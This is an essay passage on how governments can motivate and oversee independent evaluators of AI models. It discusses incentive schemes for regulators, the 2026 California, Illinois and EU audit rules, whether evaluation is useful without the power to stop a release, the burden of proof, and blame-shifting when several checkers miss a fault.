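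Developers would also have reason to choose the most lenient regulator, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The licence is supposed to prevent this, but it works only if officials can recognise leniency. Suppose they review each regulator every five years and spot a lenient one half the time. A lenient regulator would then keep its licence for about ten years on average.

A government can make the problem worse by rewarding developers for being certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of a California bill would have let the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models for three years at a time. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. A certificate from a careless body would have been worth as much in court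 as one from a careful body, so developers would have had good reason to seek the certificate that was easiest to get. Legislators removed the presumption before the bill became law.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined how a government could reward private regulators. They used an evolutionary game, a model in which companies and regulators copy the strategies that have worked best. They found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can easily fail, because companies learn how much effort regulators make and adjust their behaviour. A careful regulator then has higher costs but no unsafe companies to catch.

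Suppose, for example, that careful testing costs a regulator an extra $3 million a year and always catches unsafe companies, while careless testing never does. The bounty is $10 million. If companies behave safely whenever their regulator is careful, a careful regulator earns no bounty and loses $3 million a year. A careless regulator also earns no bounty but avoids the extra cost, so regulators stop being careful and companies stop being safe.

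Bova and colleagues recommend a "vigilant incentive", which pays every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. With the same figures, a careful regulator receives $10 million and keeps $7 million after its extra costs. A careless regulator with unsafe clients keeps $5 million on average if the government discovers its failures 50% of the time. Careful testing pays better as long as the government discovers more than 30% of the failures.

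The difficulty is reaching 30%. Officials would need repeat tests, AI models with planted faults or reports from employees, and some failures might take years to appear. The incentive also weakens when every company is safe, because a careless regulator then has nothing to miss and keeps the full $10 million. Officials would therefore have to keep checking during years without problems. The theoretical model uses no data from real regulators, but it gives an easily overlooked reason to distrust bounties. Kalkar and colleagues also reject bounties and would punish poor work by withdrawing a verifier's official status.

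### The rules at the end of 2026

Several governments have started to build parts of a mixed system. California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but its pay can't depend on the result. It must send the state a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to send its findings. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in useful knowledge but also gives the industry influence over its own checkers.

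No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider the company's audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reason to volunteer without rewarding an easy certificate as much as the early version would have.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. From January 2029 these auditors must register with the state, which can remove those who break the rules. They give their reports to the companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

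Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has that job. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly also required developers' frameworks to cover risks from models they use internally, which Apollo and others think testers neglect.

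Illinois doesn't require the auditor to test a model, however. A developer with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code asks them to supplement their own tests with independent evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after searching. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

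| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside check compulsory? | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Expected of developers that signed the code, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the checker? | The company | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The company, whatever the result | The developer | The developer |
| Who sees the report? | The law doesn't require publication | The public and the state, with redactions | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
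| What can follow a failure? | Nothing automatic | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and an order to withdraw the model |

In all three systems, the company being checked chooses and pays its evaluator. None uses a pooled fund, so the evaluator still has a reason to keep its client happy. The systems differ much more in what happens after a bad report. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million in Europe, 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. A thorough audit could cost more than the Illinois penalty for skipping it. But few large developers would openly break the law to save a few million dollars, and a repeat offender would face a larger penalty.

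The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk but generally lets suppliers check their own compliance without an outside assessor. In this respect, its rules for hiring software are weaker than its rules for frontier models. The duties for high-risk software are not due to start until December 2027.

Other American plans leave more undecided. Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it creates a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's own standards. Companies volunteer, and those that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Because the pilot covers whole systems, it could in principle suit a hiring product better than laws that deal only with catastrophes. But this support could recreate the demand for lenient certificates that California avoided, so much depends on how carefully the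 state chooses the IVOs.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would make the largest developers undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled in September, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI (now CAISSI) license the IVOs, override some state laws, and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

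The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the most prominent signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the least force, because it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It does not specify who would choose the auditor or read the report, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation "risks cheapening IVOs". Still, a company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it harder to argue that a law requiring one is impractical.

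Congress could also replace the state laws with a weaker federal law before the first compulsory audit in Illinois. The Trump administration strongly opposed them, according to Levi and colleagues.

### Evaluation without the power to stop a release

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that evaluations are of little use, or even harmful, without a law that stops dangerous models. Under a voluntary system, the developer decides whether to act on the dangers an evaluator finds. The campaigners also object that evaluations let a developer proceed until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. In their view, evaluators attract money and talent that would do more good in a campaign for such a law.

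Finding faults is only part of the job, because developers must also fix them. Suppose checkers catch 80% of serious faults and developers fix half of those, so 40% get fixed. Better testing that catches 90% would raise this to 45%. If checkers still caught only 80%, a rule that made developers fix 90% of known faults would raise it to 72%. Once testing is reasonably good, lawmakers gain more by getting developers to fix more of the faults found.

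Evaluations can change what companies do even when the evaluator has no legal power to stop a release. The British and American testers found problems that developers fixed before launch, and IBM, Microsoft and Megvii improved their face analysis programs after a public audit embarrassed them. A court can use an audit as evidence under California's law, and an insurer could charge more for a model with a bad report. These pressures work better for hiring tools than for weapons risks, because a rejected applicant can sue and an employer can switch products, while nobody can sue over an attack that hasn't happened.

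Evaluators also help prepare for stronger laws, because legislators can more easily require a test that someone already knows how to run. METR and Apollo's work inside developers gives lawmakers examples of what access to demand and which excuses to expect. But it might also persuade them that voluntary checks are enough, so the campaigners' worry about lost effort is reasonable, though hard to test.

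Governments already have some power to stop a release. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though it has had that power for only four months. The United States used export controls to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and never published its evidence. The campaigners fear the reverse, a public evaluation without the power to act on it. A better law would state in advance which findings lead to a delay. The American AI Security Act would tie release to a government review.

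The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are for biological weapons. After an inconclusive test, the model goes on sale if the government has to prove danger, but waits if the developer has to prove safety. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That would be hard for an evaluator with six weeks and redacted records to show. Since 1962, drug makers in the United States have had to prove that their products are effective as well as safe. But a drug trial measures effects on patients with one disease, while nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. A legislature could put the burden on developers for a few severe dangers, such as help with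 biological weapons, and leave it on the government for everything else.

If evaluators themselves had a veto, developers would also have much more to gain by influencing them, because an evaluator could then block a $1 billion product instead of only reporting on it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore treat an IVO's findings as evidence, and leave regulators, courts and buyers to decide what to do about them. Those decision-makers can also weigh costs and benefits that a tester shouldn't have to judge.

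### Who is to blame when several checkers miss a fault

The more checkers there are, the easier it is for each to blame another. If a model that passed every check helps with an attack, the developer can say outsiders approved it. The outside evaluator can say it only examined one training run, and the government can say its review is classified.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can make a nuclear site less safe. The guards may all fail for the same reason, or each may relax because others are on duty. Managers may also take more risks because they feel well protected. An AI developer could similarly cut its own tests because METR and UK AISI will look at the model anyway.

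In the earlier example with a shared blind spot, one diligent checker misses 30% of faults. Three checkers who slack would together miss more than that only if each missed more than 60%. With ordinary slacking, three checkers would therefore still catch more faults than one diligent checker, though at three times the cost. But the public could end up worse off if the developer also released riskier models because it trusted the checkers.

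A law can reduce blame-shifting by keeping the developer responsible for the model whatever the checkers find. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive does this. The abandoned presumption of reasonable care would instead have shifted some of the developer's risk to the injured person. Checkers should still be responsible for their own work. An evaluator that claims to have run 300 trials when it ran 50 should lose its licence, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

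Kalkar and colleagues would also have an IVO state which version it tested, for which use and under what conditions, and its finding would not extend to a new version or another setting. If several organisations worked together on a test, one would remain accountable for it. Testers would not set the rules or review their own work.

Their plan needs IVOs, a body to approve them, a fund to pay them, organisations to certify individual evaluators and validate their methods, and an arbitrator for disputes over access. A frontier developer could cope with all of these, but a company with 20 employees that sells hiring software might spend more on them than on its product, and a job applicant with a complaint might not know which one to contact.

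For the hiring product, a simpler arrangement might work. The employer would answer to applicants for its decisions, since it chose the software and can stop using it. The seller would answer to the employer for a product that did not match its description, and the evaluator would answer to the state for an inaccurate report. A rejected applicant could then complain to the employer without first finding out which company trained the model.
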